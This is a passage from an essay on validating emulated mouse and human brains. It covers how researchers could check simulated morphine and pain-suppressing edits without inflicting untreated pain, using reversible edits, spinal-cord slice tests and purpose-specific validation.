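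Testing several doses would help. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a double dose leaves the living mouse at 4 Hz and the inaccurate emulation at 1 Hz, so researchers could discover the error without causing more pain. But if the normal dose already occupies nearly all of the receptors, the mouse and the emulation would both stay near 7 Hz when it is doubled, and only a lower dose, with less pain relief, would distinguish them.

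Comparing thousands of neurons would also help, since errors in the emulation and the simulated drug are unlikely to cancel out by chance in every neuron. But they could still cancel out systematically. Modelers who don't know how strongly morphine affects each synapse might adjust the simulated drug until the emulation's firing matches the drugged mouse's. If all the emulation's excitatory synapses were too strong, this adjustment would make the drug too strong as well, so the match wouldn't be evidence that the emulation was accurate. To avoid this, modelers would have to measure the drug's effects separately or test the emulation with a second drug they hadn't used for tuning.

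In published models, neurons that behave alike in one state can behave differently in another. *How Modeling Can Reconcile Apparently Discrepant Experimental Results* describes simulated dopamine neurons that behaved almost identically until the researchers blocked one type of calcium channel. One neuron then stopped firing and another barely changed, although they differed only slightly in how many sodium and calcium channels they had. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, report that circuits with similar behavior also sometimes respond very differently to such changes. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) calls the responses of such neurons "highly variable and unpredictable". None of these papers concerns pain, but the same reasoning applies to any drug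 that acts on channels or synapses.

### Checking pain relief without causing pain

The drug comparison also leads to a circular argument. Researchers expect simulated morphine to relieve an emulated mouse's pain because real morphine relieves a living mouse's pain, but that inference depends on the emulation's pain circuits working like a living mouse's. To check that they do, researchers would have to activate those circuits without morphine, which the simulated morphine was meant to avoid.

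Suppose an emulated mouse on simulated morphine doesn't lick its paws on a hot plate. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Is the mouse in pain? | Would it lick without the drug? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug relieves the pain | No | Yes |
| An error stops heat signals from reaching the brain | Probably not | No |
| The drug suppresses licking but not pain | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary drug trials avoid part of this problem by giving some patients a placebo. If patients given the placebo after bunion surgery report more pain than those given the drug, the drug has probably worked. Without the placebo group, low pain scores might only mean that the operation doesn't hurt much.

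Researchers can't make this comparison if they never run the emulation untreated. Even an untreated run would reveal only the second explanation. To distinguish the first from the third, they would need other evidence, such as recordings from the neurons linked to unpleasantness or an emulated person's own report.

Under the second explanation, the emulation would probably feel no pain from the plate, but researchers would wrongly credit the drug. If they later corrected the tracing error and kept the same dose, the emulation might be in pain for the first time, and the researchers would have no reason to expect it.

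Some checks on the simulated drug don't require pain. Buprenorphine makes healthy mice more active, so an emulated mouse on simulated buprenorphine should become more active too. If it doesn't, the model or the simulated drug is wrong. If it does, the simulated drug probably works in the circuits that control activity, though it might still fail in the spinal cord.

### Partial remedies

Reversible edits are the most useful remedy, because they let modelers separate the effects of an edit from errors in the model. Modelers can record every number they change, restore the unedited emulation exactly, and give both versions the same harmless test. Suppose neurons in the visual cortex fire at 10 Hz in the living mouse, 9 Hz in the unedited emulation and 8 Hz in the edited one. Errors in the model account for 1 Hz of the mismatch, and the edit accounts for the other 1 Hz. Without the unedited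 run, an edit might even make the copy look more accurate than it is. If errors had raised the rate to 11 Hz and the edit lowered it to 10 Hz, the edited version would match the mouse only because the edit offset the errors.

Because an emulation's activity is chaotic, researchers would have to average many runs of both the edited and unedited versions. If the emulation's pain starts in the brain, the unedited runs could also hurt it, even during a test of its eyesight.

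Researchers could test some untreated pain circuits separately, with no brain connected. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose scoring models at three levels. At the level of synapses, a model would have to predict how signals change under drugs the modelers had not used to build it. For single cells, it would have to predict the effects of changing their channels, and for whole circuits, the effects of interventions such as switching neurons on with light. They want researchers to agree on the tests and publish them in advance, so nobody can choose them after seeing the results.

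The dorsal horn of the spinal cord would be a good place to start. MacDonald and colleagues have measured how much current it takes to trigger glutamate release in slices of mouse spinal cord, with and without naloxone. Modelers could run the same experiment on an emulated slice. Few people think a slice of spinal cord can feel pain, so the untreated condition would raise little concern.

This would test the first synapses in the pathway, but not the brain's control over them or the circuits that make pain unpleasant. The closer a part comes to producing the unpleasantness, the less sure researchers can be that running it alone is harmless. Even if every part is accurate, wrong connections between them can make the whole inaccurate. Brunton and colleagues make a similar point about joining an accurate brain to an accurate body.

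Researchers could test whatever remains with brief, weak stimuli. A one-second touch with a warm probe would show whether the signal reaches the right neurons. But the response to a weak stimulus may not predict the response to a strong one. García Alanis and colleagues studied simulated systems with two stable states. Such a system returns to its original state after a small push, but a larger push can move it to the other state, where it stays. If lasting pain after an injury resembles a second stable state, an emulation could pass every mild test and still respond wrongly to a broken leg.

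Their results also offer some hope that a few tests could be enough. They trained one model on 60 simulated systems that had received inputs and another on systems left alone. They then used both models to predict how 20 new systems would respond. With only two to five measurements of each new system, the first model made smaller errors. Researchers with plenty of data on how living mice respond to injury might likewise need only a few painful tests of each emulated mouse. But the simulated systems were far simpler than a brain, and the measurements contained no noise.

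The result of a successful test would also apply to every exact copy of the emulation. Ten one-second pinches of one emulated mouse could support thousands of later experiments on its copies, which isn't true of living mice because no two are identical. Sandberg's precautionary principle would allow the pinches if they were acceptable in a living mouse. Modelers would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the relevant part of the model. An early version full of errors might also suffer more from a pinch than a mouse would.

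Researchers could test these methods before using them on anything that might feel. The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge, in which researchers try to reconstruct artificial networks whose wiring and activity the organizers already know. The organizers could add a simulated drug to a small network, show researchers only the drugged activity, and ask them to predict the undrugged activity. The results would show how often the mistake in the 13 Hz example occurs in practice.

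### How faithful, and for what?

The amount of pain that validation requires depends on how researchers want to use the emulation.

| Purpose | What has to match | Does validation require untreated pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the visual cortex | Visual responses of an awake, unhurt mouse | No |
| Testing a drug that blocks nociceptors | Nociceptors and part of the spinal cord, with and without the drug | Probably not, if no brain is attached |
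| Studying how mice learn to avoid harm | Pain signals and the learning they cause | Yes, unless another warning can replace pain |
| Testing a drug that makes pain less unpleasant | The whole pain system, with and without the drug | Yes |
| Copying a particular person | Memories, personality and the person's responses to pain | Yes, for a complete match |

For vision research, a pain-free emulation may match the real animals better than an unprotected one, because the mice in most vision experiments are not supposed to be in pain. Vision is also a sensible place to develop the methods. Kording and colleagues suggest testing their approach first on the retina, because researchers can control exactly what light enters it, record its output spikes and identify most of its cell types.

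The required accuracy also affects which models pass. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for small groups of neurons that could still perform a larger network's task. Under a strict limit on error, only one of the groups it found passed. When the limit was twice as loose, at least three different groups passed, each with about 150 neurons. Removing one particular neuron from the first group destroyed its performance, but two of the other groups passed without it.

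A vision researcher who needs only the right output could use any of the three models. Their differences matter to someone who wants to silence a pathway, because an edit that stops the signal in one model might do nothing in another that passed the same test. Researchers should therefore validate an emulation more strictly before using it to predict the effect of an edit than before using it to study ordinary behavior.

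Some of this would be easier with emulated people, who could agree to a brief pinch with the edit switched off, say whether it felt as they remembered, and ask for the edit back. Some might decide that confirming a complete match wasn't worth the pinch. A mouse can't agree to the test or compare the pinch with earlier ones, so researchers would have to decide whether their experiment needed a faithful copy of its pain.
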